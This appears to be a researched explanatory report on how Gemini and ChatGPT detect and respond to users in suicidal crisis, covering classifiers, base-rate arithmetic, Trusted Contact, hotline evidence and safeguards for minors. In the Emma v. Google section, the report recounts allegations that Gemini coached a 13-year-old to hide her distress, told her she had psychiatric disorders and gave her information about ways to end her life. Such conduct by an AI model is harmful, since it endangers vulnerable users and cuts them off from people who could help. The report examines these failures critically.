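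ChatGPT's own panel has a much looser trigger. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says that a small message headed "Help is available" or "Just checking in" may appear when the company's systems detect content that could relate to mental or emotional distress. That content can be something the user types or a page they view in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Someone could therefore see the panel just because they opened an article.

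OpenAI's posts about these layers don't include error rates for the classifiers, the router or the monitoring, but the company has published scores for replies. OpenAI reports that with the October 2025 model, the share of replies that broke none of its content rules rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in a test category for self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for self-harm instructions. The test cases were again deliberately hard. The scores are only indirect evidence about detection, because a model can miss a user's distress entirely and still pass by giving a harmless answer.

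### Why long conversations are harder

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. This was the most consequential of its admissions that month, because people who confide in a chatbot for hours are among those who most need the safeguards.

OpenAI didn't explain the cause in that post, but the way language models work suggests one. A model bases each reply on the text before it. At the start of a chat, its training is the main influence. After several hundred messages, it is also influenced by the long conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and it tends to continue in the same manner. If those replies have been intimate or gloomy, the next one probably will be too.

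A system that checks messages one at a time can miss a gradual change, because each message may be only slightly darker than the last. Saltz and Leibowicz found that all the companies they discuss have, at minimum, filters that react to words or phrases in a single message. They call degradation over many messages a known challenge across the industry, and add that a chatbot with memory can still miss an escalating pattern, even while that memory makes it feel closer to the user.

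Two sets of tests from 2026 found that AI models can miss signs that a user is in danger. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company Mpathic evaluated six major models and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that most models were too willing to carry out a task, such as a piece of creative writing, when the user's distress should have been apparent. Its chief scientist told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that" (*Study*, 2026). A task gives the model something to attend to besides the user's distress, and doing what the user asks is usually right.

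In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, which it had based on real-world scenarios and selected because they were likely to make a model fail. This was encouraging, especially since the company had admitted to the problem only two months before. But it didn't publish the size of the set or define "reliable", and the result depends heavily on that definition.

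If 95% is the share of whole conversations that went well, only one in 20 of a deliberately difficult set went wrong. If it is the share of individual replies, long chats could go wrong far more often. For example, if a chat contains 20 replies where the model could go wrong, each with an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 64%. Failures in a real conversation are not independent, so the true figure would differ.

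### What safety summaries add

Some warning signs are spread over several conversations. A user might mention on Monday that they have found a new home for their dog, then start a new chat on Thursday and ask for help listing their passwords for their sister. Either message is ordinary by itself, but a person who heard both might ask whether something was wrong.

OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 to connect cases like this. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. ChatGPT uses them later only if they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and it is trained to respond by calming the situation, withholding details or suggesting something safer. The summaries are separate from the memory feature that personalizes ChatGPT.

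OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time" and hasn't said how long that is. A short period keeps one terrible night from affecting how the system treats someone long afterward, but it also gives the system less of the history that clinicians find useful. Notes that lasted a few days would help with a crisis that develops over a week but could miss one that develops over months, as the alleged decline in Raine did.

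The company reported these gains in safe responses on tests that it designed to be difficult:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The summaries probably contributed little to the 50% gain, because in a single conversation the model already has the earlier messages. That gain more likely came from OpenAI's updated policies and from training the model to notice when an earlier remark changes the meaning of a later request. The 39% gain is a better measure of how much the summaries help.

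OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind these percentages. A 50% gain could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, which would still be alarming, or from 60% to 90%. A rate can't exceed 100%, so if the gains are relative, the rate before the 50% gain was at most about 67%, and the rate before the 39% gain was at most about 72%. So ChatGPT had been failing to give the intended response at least a quarter of the time on these hard cases, and at least a third of the time in the long conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the highest possible starting rates were lower still.

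This result is compatible with the claim seven months earlier of over 95% reliability in long conversations, though the two seem inconsistent. They come from different tests, and the later one looked specifically for danger that became clear only over time. The difference shows how much a score depends on which hard cases the company chooses.

OpenAI also had the notes graded. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters more because a mistake in a note carries over into later chats. If a note wrongly recorded a suicide plan, ChatGPT would respond too cautiously to harmless questions, and if a note left out a real plan, it would not be cautious enough. The average doesn't show which mistake is more common. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without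 the notes, so the notes don't seem to make ordinary chats much worse.

The summaries currently cover self-harm and harm to others, so they might not have caught the early stages of what the Gavalas family describes, a growing set of false beliefs with no talk of harm. Google's April announcement does not mention a similar way to carry warning signs from one Gemini conversation to the next.

### The base-rate problem

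Even a very good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 give an idea of how rare these conversations are:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

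Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. In the first row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

At a rate of 0.15%, a million weekly users would include 1,500 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 998,500 without them. A detector that caught 90% of the first group and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the second would correctly flag 1,350 people, miss 150, and flag about 999 by mistake. Only 57% of its flags would be right, despite the low false-alarm rate. The 90% and 0.1% rates are assumptions, because neither company has published such rates for its own system.

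The result is very sensitive to that small error rate:

| Assumed rate of wrong flags | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |

In the last row, the detector correctly classifies 99% of unaffected users, but there are so many of them that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the people in danger by more than six to one. In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. To catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations, the company wrote, "we have to tolerate some false positives."

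A larger share of flags would be wrong if a detector checked individual messages instead of users, because dangerous messages are rarer than users in danger. Out of a million messages, 500 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With the same assumed rates, a detector would flag 450 of them correctly and about 1,000 others by mistake, so 31% of its flags would be right. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week would also have nearly a 10% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors were independent.

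The 0.15% is uncertain because OpenAI needs some kind of detector to produce it. If the company counted the flags in the middle row of the table, it would report 0.23% when the true share was 0.15%. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change its numbers significantly and that the estimates may shift as its methods improve. The estimates also cover only ChatGPT. Google's April announcement includes no such estimate, and people may use Gemini differently.

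A correct flag also doesn't mean that the person would have attempted suicide, only that they showed the signs the detector was looking for. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as estimating that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Some clinicians doubt that sorting people into risk levels is useful, because a "low-risk" person may act on thoughts they never voiced and a "high-risk" one may already have recovered. The mental health field can't predict who will attempt suicide, and a chatbot company can't expect to either. A more realistic goal is to notice people who are suffering and might welcome help, which would include many of those flagged "wrongly".

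### Why a panel can be wrong more often than a message to a relative

How many false positives are acceptable depends on what the system does with a flag. OpenAI describes its panel as a "gentle check-in". A novelist who sees it while working on a sad chapter can ignore it, and nobody else learns about it. If only 12% of the detector's flags were correct, about seven people would see the panel needlessly for each person who showed signs of planning suicide. Most people would probably accept that many brief annoyances if one person got a timely offer of help.

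A message to a relative is much harder to undo. If the novelist's brother gets one, he will think his sister may be suicidal, and he may not believe her when she explains that it was only a chapter. She has lost some privacy and may stop using the chatbot for anything personal. The harm could be serious in a family that has a history of abuse or would react badly to what she had been discussing. It would be hard to defend sending seven mistaken messages for each correct one.

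An alert is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, where p is the chance that a flag is right, B is the good that a correct alert does, and C is the harm that a wrong one does. At a p of 12%, B has to be more than seven times as large as C. For a panel it probably is, because C is close to zero. For a message to a relative, C is much larger, so the company needs a higher p before sending one. It can raise p with a stricter trigger, a second check by a person, or both.

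OpenAI uses both. The monitoring looks for a serious safety concern, a much narrower target than the panel's, which is possible distress, and a person reviews each case before a notification goes out. OpenAI concedes that even then a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". Review alone could not make up for a loose trigger, because with a billion weekly users the detector in the middle row of the table would produce about 2.3 million flags a week, far too many for a small team to read.

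A stricter system misses more people in danger. In October 2026, a report found that ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal teenagers had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Unless it builds a better detector, a company that alerts relatives has to accept either some failures of this kind or more false alarms.

Correct alerts can do harm too. Saltz and Leibowicz describe people who avoid hotlines or hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being visited by police or committed to a hospital. If users expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop telling it the truth, which will leave the detector with less evidence. Trusted Contact reduces this risk for adults by letting them choose who is alerted and remove that person at any time.

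People who see the panel every time they mention a bad day may learn to ignore it, or to phrase things so that it doesn't appear. But this drawback is small enough that Google can reasonably set Gemini to react to fairly weak signs, as long as it only shows the panel. If Google releases the parent alerts that Schenck found in its code, it will need a stricter trigger for those than for the one-touch interface, and much better evidence of how often that trigger is wrong.

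## What happens once a crisis is detected?

Once Gemini detects a crisis, it offers a hotline and leaves the next step to the user. ChatGPT also offers hotlines, and OpenAI can alert a Trusted Contact if the user has enrolled one.

### Gemini's one-touch interface

An adult Gemini user sees a panel with options to call a crisis hotline, text it, chat with a counselor online or open the hotline's website. Having several options helps because someone with family in the next room may be able to type but not talk. The user can continue the conversation with Gemini, and Google designs the replies at this stage to encourage the person to seek help.

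Jones Bell and Richardson write that the option to reach the hotline stays visible "once the interface is activated". Tolomia took this to mean that the panel stays after the user engages with it. If so, someone who ignored it at first could lose sight of it, though they most need it to stay. Google's wording better fits the simpler reading that the panel stays from the moment it appears.

A user who taps an option leaves the chatbot for a human service. Google's announcement doesn't describe any way to pass the conversation to the counselor, so the user presumably has to explain everything again. If the user taps nothing, Google describes no further step, and nobody else learns of the crisis.

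Google has not announced a change to this since April. Schenck found unreleased parent alerts in the company's code, but they show no sign of an equivalent for adults.

### ChatGPT with and without a Trusted Contact

ChatGPT shows adult users helplines for their own country. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it also encourages them to talk to a mental health professional or a loved one, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases. If the user has not enrolled a Trusted Contact, the process ends there, much as it does in Gemini.

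Trusted Contact adds several steps, the first two of which have to happen before the crisis:

1. **Invitation.** The user opens the settings, enters the name and email address of another adult, and ticks a consent box. A phone number is optional, though OpenAI recommends it. Each account can have only one contact.
2. **Acceptance.** The contact has a week to accept. Until they do, the feature is inactive.
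3. **Warning.** If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin.
4. **Review.** A small team of trained reviewers examines the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.
5. **Notification.** If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It explains in general terms why OpenAI is writing and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

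The sample message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* names the user and mentions a conversation about suicide that may indicate a serious safety concern. It also warns that the system may have misread how the person feels. The contact therefore learns the general subject, but not whether the user described a plan or how recently the conversation took place.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask the user plainly about suicide, because research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. If the user doesn't answer, the contact should try another channel and consider asking someone else to check on them. If the user may be in immediate danger, the contact should call emergency services. OpenAI stresses that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe.

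The feature's scope may have narrowed since its launch. OpenAI wrote in May that talk of self-harm could trigger a notification, but the current help pages refer only to suicide. This could be just a change of wording, or it might mean that talk of self-harm without suicidal intent no longer triggers a notification.

The table shows how the paths differ for an adult whose crisis the system has recognized.

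| | Gemini | ChatGPT, no contact | ChatGPT, contact enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the screen | Hotline options that stay visible | Local helplines | Local helplines and a warning that OpenAI may notify the contact |
| Human review | None described | None described for self-harm | Target of under an hour |
| If the user does nothing | The options stay on the screen | No further step described | Reviewers may still alert the contact |

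The last row shows the main difference between the products. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable or unwilling to ask for help, and only the path on the right can still bring in another person, if the user agreed to this beforehand.

### Does OpenAI tell the police?

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. It said it might refer threats against other people to the police if reviewers found an imminent risk of serious physical harm.

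OpenAI has not announced a reversal of that policy for adults. By April 2026 it was using firmer language about threats to others, writing in a post that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. For users at risk of self-harm, the same post lists crisis resources, loved ones and emergency help, but doesn't mention the police. The policy probably still stands, although the post doesn't repeat the 2025 statement.

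OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company didn't break the figure down by type of case, but the post that gave it was about violence and weapons. Even if every referral had concerned suicide, 200 in three months would be very few compared with the estimated 1.5 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026), which could show how many referrals concern suicide if it counts them separately from those about violence.

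The policy could be less strict than it sounds in two places. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact police or other emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it couldn't reach a parent. OpenAI also says in its Trusted Contact help pages that it may share information related to contacts with authorities if the law requires it or safety makes it necessary. That wording allows disclosure in an emergency but doesn't commit the company to it.

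The case for calling the police is that they can reach someone within minutes, when a relative may be asleep or in another city. But OpenAI may not know where the user is, it can flag someone who isn't in danger, and users who fear a police visit may stop being honest with the chatbot. With Trusted Contact, OpenAI leaves the decision to someone who probably knows where the user lives and can phone the user first. The contact may still call the police, but they have to decide whether to do so with very little information.

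### Objections to Trusted Contact

**Few people may enroll.** Users must set up Trusted Contact in advance, so it protects only those who know about it. An NPR reporter looking into this in September 2026 had never seen a notice about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague created a new account and saw no mention of it during the process. When she asked the chatbot about it by voice, it first suggested she was thinking of another app.

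OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no number. It was not available in voice conversations at the time, though the company was working on that. A spokesperson said ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when a user in a text conversation seems to have suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

That suggestion comes late, because a user in acute distress has to choose someone and fill in a form, and the invited person still has to accept. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, tried the process and found it simple, but thought it might have been harder if she had been very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do this with one screen when people create an account.

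If, for example, 2% of the 1.5 million people with explicit signs each week had a Trusted Contact, OpenAI could alert someone for at most 30,000 of them. The other 1.47 million would have only the helplines and the chatbot's replies. The 2% is an assumption, and people who worry about their mental health may enroll at a higher rate than others.

**The people who most need to nominate someone may be the least likely to do it.** Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. That belief is a reason not to nominate anyone. She expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant, and doubts that a chatbot can help them overcome that reluctance as a trained clinician might.

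According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Sophie Rottenberg, who died in 2024 at 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Trusted Contact didn't exist then, and even if it had, she might have declined to use it for the same reason she told nobody else.

The evidence for the feature comes from people who have already opened up to others. Whiteside's organization held focus groups with members of its peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts. They said they would like to choose someone in advance, "while they were thinking clearly", to contact when the thoughts became overwhelming. They already know that contact with others helps them, so someone like Rottenberg may not share their enthusiasm. But at least some people at high risk want this kind of help.

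**Notifying a contact reduces the user's privacy.** OpenAI responds that the notification is brief and contains nothing from the chat, which protects a user who has written about an affair or a problem at work. But the contact still learns the most sensitive fact, that the user may have discussed suicide, and OpenAI's reviewers see more than the contact does. Users agree to this when they enroll, though someone who enrolled while calm may feel differently months later.

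OpenAI says it will not send a conversation for human review or notify the contact unless ChatGPT has displayed the warning. This is a stronger assurance than a general promise of privacy because users can tell what to expect in each conversation.

**The trusted contact may be unsafe.** People can misjudge those close to them, and a relationship can turn bad after enrollment. OpenAI says users choose the contact and can remove that person at any time. *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises users to choose someone they can be honest with and who is likely to respond with care.

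OpenAI sends removed contacts a brief message, so a controlling partner who had pressured someone into enrolling them would find out about the removal. Silent removal would be safer for such users, but well-meaning contacts would wrongly expect to still hear about a crisis. OpenAI could let users choose whether to notify the contact.

OpenAI has taken more care with the opposite case, when the contact wants to leave. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, the user learns only that the person can't take the role at this time, which can happen for several reasons. This vagueness should make a distressed user less likely to feel rejected. But each account can have only one contact, so the user has none until someone else accepts.

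**Help may come too late.** The target of under an hour covers only the review, and the contact then has to see the message and reach the user. OpenAI has not said how often it meets the target, and the Pulitzer Center describes a review team too small for its workload. The company answers that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that the helplines appear in the meantime. That description is fair, but it means the feature suits a crisis that builds over an evening better than one that lasts a few minutes.

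Higher enrollment would make delays harder to avoid. If all 30,000 people in the example above needed a review, about 180 cases would arrive every hour. At ten minutes per case, 30 reviewers would have to be on duty around the clock. The actual number of cases should be lower because reviewers see only conversations that the monitoring flags as serious, though false positives would add to it.

**Users may go silent.** ChatGPT warns the user before a reviewer has looked at the case, so someone who dreads the notification could close the app or learn to avoid certain words. Schenck raised the same worry about the alerts in Google's code, that a notice to teenagers could stop them from sharing their struggles. OpenAI could avoid this in the short run by alerting contacts secretly, but users would soon find out and trust the chatbot less.

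The warning can also help, because it gives the user a chance to call the contact first, with suggested wording. A conversation the user starts is likely to go better than one that begins with an unexpected alert. OpenAI has published no data on how many users call first and how many stop writing, so outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

Despite these objections, a user with a well-chosen contact is no worse off than one who has only a hotline panel, unless fear of the notification keeps them from being honest. The feature's low visibility is the easiest weakness to fix and probably the most serious, since people who have never heard of the feature can't benefit from it.

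### Does a hotline on the screen lead people to use it?

Both products depend heavily on referral, and most users get nothing else. A referral helps only if the person notices the panel, decides to use it, gets through to someone and benefits from the conversation. If 1,000 people saw a panel, 10% used it and 80% of those got through, 80 people would speak to a counselor. These rates are invented because neither Google's announcement nor OpenAI's posts on its safeguards give the real ones.

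The best evidence on whether people decide to use a referral comes from a different kind of product, Koko, a mental health app on which users supported one another. *Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform for increasing the use of crisis services* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes a trial in which classifiers identified posts that suggested a current crisis, and the app then offered crisis services. Only 21.8% of the people in crisis said they were "very likely" to use them. The most common reasons for reluctance were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

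Half of the users in the trial also received a short automated exchange that addressed such barriers. At a follow-up several hours later, reported use of crisis services was 23% higher in that group. If 20 of every 100 people would otherwise have used a service, that increase would bring the number to about 25. Only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up, and they reported their own behavior, so the true effect could be smaller. The trial also compared two kinds of referral, so it can't show how much better a panel is than no panel.

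Gemini's one-touch button saves people the effort of copying a number, but effort was not among the most common barriers on Koko. Someone who just wants to chat already has a chatbot in front of them and may see no reason to leave it for a stranger. The option to chat with a counselor should help a little. Gemini and ChatGPT could help more by asking what is holding the person back and addressing that concern, as the exchange on Koko did.

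There is better evidence for the last point, that talking with a counselor helps. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centers at the start and end of their calls. Suicidality fell significantly during the call. Among the 380 callers reached again within about three weeks, hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall.

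The study had no comparison group because researchers can't refuse to answer calls from suicidal people. Some callers would have felt better anyway, since people tend to call at their worst moments. The 65% who didn't take part in the follow-up may also have fared differently from those who did. Still, a drop within a single call is hard to explain by time alone.

The evidence for online chat is similar but weaker. Gould, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before and after they used the chat service of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which became 988 in 2022. About two-thirds of the suicidal users said the chat had helped, and just under half said they felt less suicidal afterward. These are self-reports from right after the chat, and people who left early are less likely to have completed the second survey.

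All three studies concern services other than general-purpose chatbots. They provide good evidence that a hotline helps many people who reach it, and some evidence that most people who see a referral will not follow it. Google's defense in Gavalas, that Gemini referred the man to a hotline many times, is consistent with most people not following referrals. The companies could easily improve on this evidence. Google could count how many people tap each option on its panel, and a randomized test of two versions of the accompanying reply would show which leads more people to a counselor, without denying anyone the hotline.

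### Can the hotlines take more people?

If the panels work, more people will contact hotlines, which will need enough staff to answer. Google.org's $30 million is meant to help with this, but Jones Bell and Richardson don't name the hotlines that will receive the money or set a target, such as a shorter wait.

Google's contribution comes to $10 million a year if spread evenly over three years. If a full-time counselor costs a hotline $60,000 a year and handles 1,800 conversations, that would pay for about 167 counselors, who could handle about 300,000 conversations a year. If 1% of the 1.5 million ChatGPT users with explicit signs each week contacted a hotline, they would add 780,000 conversations a year. Google's contribution would cover less than two-fifths of those, before counting anyone Gemini refers.

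The example depends on its assumptions, and the money would go further where wages are lower or volunteers answer the phones. But it suggests that $30 million is a useful contribution to a large shared cost, and that companies with hundreds of millions of users could add more demand than that money pays for.

Google is working with ReflexAI on training. On ReflexAI's simulation platform, Prepare, trainees can make mistakes without hurting anyone and repeat an exercise as often as they need, while experienced counselors spend less time playing the caller. This could let new volunteers start answering calls sooner. Besides the $4 million and the use of Gemini, Google is lending technical experts for free through its Google.org Fellows program.

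Not all of this will reach crisis lines, however. Google's named priority partners for the new stage, Erika's Lighthouse and Educators Thriving, are education organizations. Better-prepared teachers may notice a student in trouble earlier, but they won't shorten the wait for an adult who has just tapped "call" in Gemini. Simulated practice also can't replace the salaries and volunteer hours that keep a hotline open at night. To show that the funding had increased capacity, the hotlines would need to report how many contacts they answered, how long people waited, and how many gave up waiting, both before and after receiving it.

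## How does each company protect minors?

Google restricts what Gemini says to minors and lets adults switch the chatbot off. OpenAI also restricts ChatGPT's replies to minors, and it can alert a parent if a teenager seems to be in danger. An alert matters most when a teenager is hiding a crisis from their family, as a 13-year-old in North Carolina allegedly did for months. Her parents' lawsuit, Emma v. Google, is a hard test of Google's safeguards because she wasn't using the Gemini app.

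### What Gemini should not say to a minor

HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) cites a Common Sense Media study in which 72% of teenagers had interacted with AI companions and 12% had used them for emotional or mental health support.

Google tries to keep Gemini from acting as a companion or claiming to be human with minors. Jones Bell and Richardson write that these limits extend to claiming human attributes. If a boy asks what Gemini's first day of high school was like, it should answer that it is an AI and never had one. A made-up memory might comfort him, but it would also encourage him to see the chatbot as someone who has been through the same thing.

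Gemini should also avoid language that simulates intimacy, such as "I feel closer to you than to anyone", or expresses needs, such as "Please stay, I get lonely when you go". Expressing needs may do more harm, because a kind child could feel responsible for the chatbot and guilty about logging off.

These limits apply even if a parent hasn't set anything up, but they can work only if Google knows that the user is a minor.

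### Age and parental controls at Google

The April announcement doesn't explain how Gemini identifies minors. The controls available to adults depend on the child's age and type of account. Parents manage a younger child's account through Family Link, Google's parental control service. Users aged 13 to 17 can manage their own accounts or choose whether to accept parental controls, according to *Google Search* (2026), Common Sense Media's assessment of the AI features in Google's search engine.

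With Family Link, parents can approve apps, set screen time limits and turn off Gemini. Google told PBS that parents can also block Google Search on Android devices and in the Chrome browser (Grabenstein, 2026, *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*). SafeSearch, which is on by default for users under 18, filters sexual and violent content but does not turn off AI answers.

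Google states in a guide to AI for schools that a student's school and personal accounts are not connected. If a parent blocks Gemini at home, this presumably does not affect the school laptop, where the school's administrators choose the settings.

None of these controls alerts an adult if a child is in crisis. In November, Google had still not released the parent alerts that Schenck found in its code.

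### Emma v. Google

AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search, runs on Gemini but is separate from the Gemini app. The parents of a seventh grader in Charlotte, North Carolina, whom her lawyers call "Emma," allege that she began using it heavily in December 2025 on a Chromebook her school required, and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March 2026. The school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not Search, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Her lawyers at the EdTech Law Center write that she never looked for a chatbot and that AI Mode appeared one day while she was searching.

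The parents allege that Gemini convinced her she had several major psychological disorders, gave her information about ways to end her life, and coached her to hide her distress from family and friends. At one point she asked Gemini how to stop her "addiction" to talking with AI. Her parents learned of the danger in time and took her for an emergency psychiatric evaluation. She now has weekly therapy, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026).

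The warning came on March 17, when the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral". Emma had allegedly started it on February 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). News reports credit the school with telling her parents. Her lawyers say the parents were warned by a former counselor, who had left the school nine months earlier but still received the alert because the school had misconfigured the software. Emma's mother, who was away from home, logged in to the school account and saw her daughter writing a suicide note, and Emma's father intervened.

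The family says Google's products never issued an alert. Another company's software reacted to a document, while the conversations with Gemini held months of earlier evidence. The family also alleges that Google hides records of student chats from schools and parents, although people with personal accounts can read their own in full. If so, a teacher worried about Emma in January could not have checked her chats.

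Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda said the company was reviewing the claims and took them "very seriously". Google also says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Emma was able to keep going back, so the safeguards were obviously insufficient. The full chats are not public, so outsiders can't tell how often AI Mode suggested a hotline or what it wrote afterward.

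The parents filed the complaint on Monday, November 2, in Santa Clara County Superior Court, a California state court, though their lawyers give the filing date as Wednesday, November 4, the day they announced it. The case moved to federal court that Wednesday, according to Law360. The parents bring eight claims, including negligence, defective design and a claim under California's companion chatbot law. No ruling has been reported as of early December.

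### Do the April features cover AI Mode?

Google's April features came too late to help Emma. It is unclear whether they would reach a student in her position today, because Jones Bell and Richardson write only about Gemini and don't mention AI Mode, Search or school accounts.

Common Sense Media tested Google's AI Mode between May 19 and July 1, 2026, on accounts it had set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. The testers judged that a hotline or medical referral was necessary in 214 cases, and AI Mode gave one in 77% of them. For suicidal thoughts, it did so 96% of the time. Google objected that the testers had used "ambiguous and contrived" queries and said it couldn't reproduce many of the responses.

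Given the 96% result, a student who told AI Mode about suicidal thoughts would now probably see a referral. But that referral could be one line in a reply, and the published results don't show that AI Mode has the one-touch interface or keeps the hotline in view for the rest of the conversation. Common Sense Media ran these tests on family accounts, and school accounts may behave differently. Until Google says otherwise, parents and schools shouldn't assume that the April features apply to AI Mode or school accounts.

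Even if all of Gemini's safeguards had applied, they would not have prevented much of the alleged harm. The limits on companionship and intimacy govern how Gemini presents itself, so they would not stop it from telling a child in a neutral tone that she has a psychiatric disorder, or from helping her hide an injury. Gemini's training against false beliefs is more relevant, if it applies in AI Mode, but a 13-year-old who describes real sadness and asks what is wrong with her isn't stating an obvious delusion. The one-touch interface would have offered Emma a hotline but would not have alerted her parents.

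### What schools can switch off

Emma's school had tried to keep students away from chatbots. Administrators can turn the Gemini app on or off by grade, but they have had no way to remove AI Mode or AI Overviews (automatic summaries) while keeping ordinary search results. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* reported in July that a school could restrict Gemini and enforce SafeSearch, and its students could still use AI Mode.

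In August, Google also turned on a Gemini tab in its Classroom software by default for many younger students. The change affected only schools that had already allowed the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, but several administrators learned of it afterward, according to *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* by Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Torney adds that once Gemini is on, a school can't stop students from discussing personal or mental health topics with it.

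Google announced a different approach on November 3, the day after Emma's parents sued, in a post by Phillips (2026), *Designing responsible AI for learning*. Search, Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom will be "entirely off" for school students until administrators turn them on, according to Google's wording as quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*. BNN Bloomberg reported that the AI features in Search were not among the tools Google would disable by default, but Google's wording covers them because it includes Search itself.

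The change is due to start in the United States early next year, according to *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026). Google attributes it to feedback from schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers. It was announced one day after the suit, too soon to be a response to it.

A school that refuses the AI will also lose Search because, as Phillips put it, "Search and AI are deeply integrated." Schools that turn Search on will be able to choose between the existing AI features and a new one for schoolwork, but won't have an option without AI. Few schools will want to give up the most widely used search engine, so many students like Emma will probably still have a chatbot on their laptops, though under the new default an adult will at least have to make the decision.

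Students and parents go further in a class action filed in a Texas federal court on December 1, asking the court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). The EdTech Law Center is also one of the firms in that case.

### Linked accounts in ChatGPT

OpenAI's parental controls begin with an invitation by email or phone number, which either the parent or the teenager can send. The other person has to accept. One parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists about a dozen settings that the parent then controls. These matter most in a crisis:

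| Setting | Default | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Less graphic content, romantic or violent role-play and extreme beauty ideals |
| Saved memories | On in most places | ChatGPT can use personal details it has saved |
| Voice Mode | On | The teenager can talk with ChatGPT aloud |
| Quiet hours | Off | ChatGPT is unavailable at times the parent chooses |
| Safety notifications | On | The parent may hear about a serious danger |

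Quiet hours might have helped in a case like Emma's, since her lawyers describe sessions that ran late into the night, but parents have to set the hours themselves. If a parent turns off the filter for sensitive content, the other protections for teenagers stay in place.

Parents should also check whether OpenAI can use their teenager's conversations to improve its models. In August, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed that setting as off by default, but by late October the company listed it as on.

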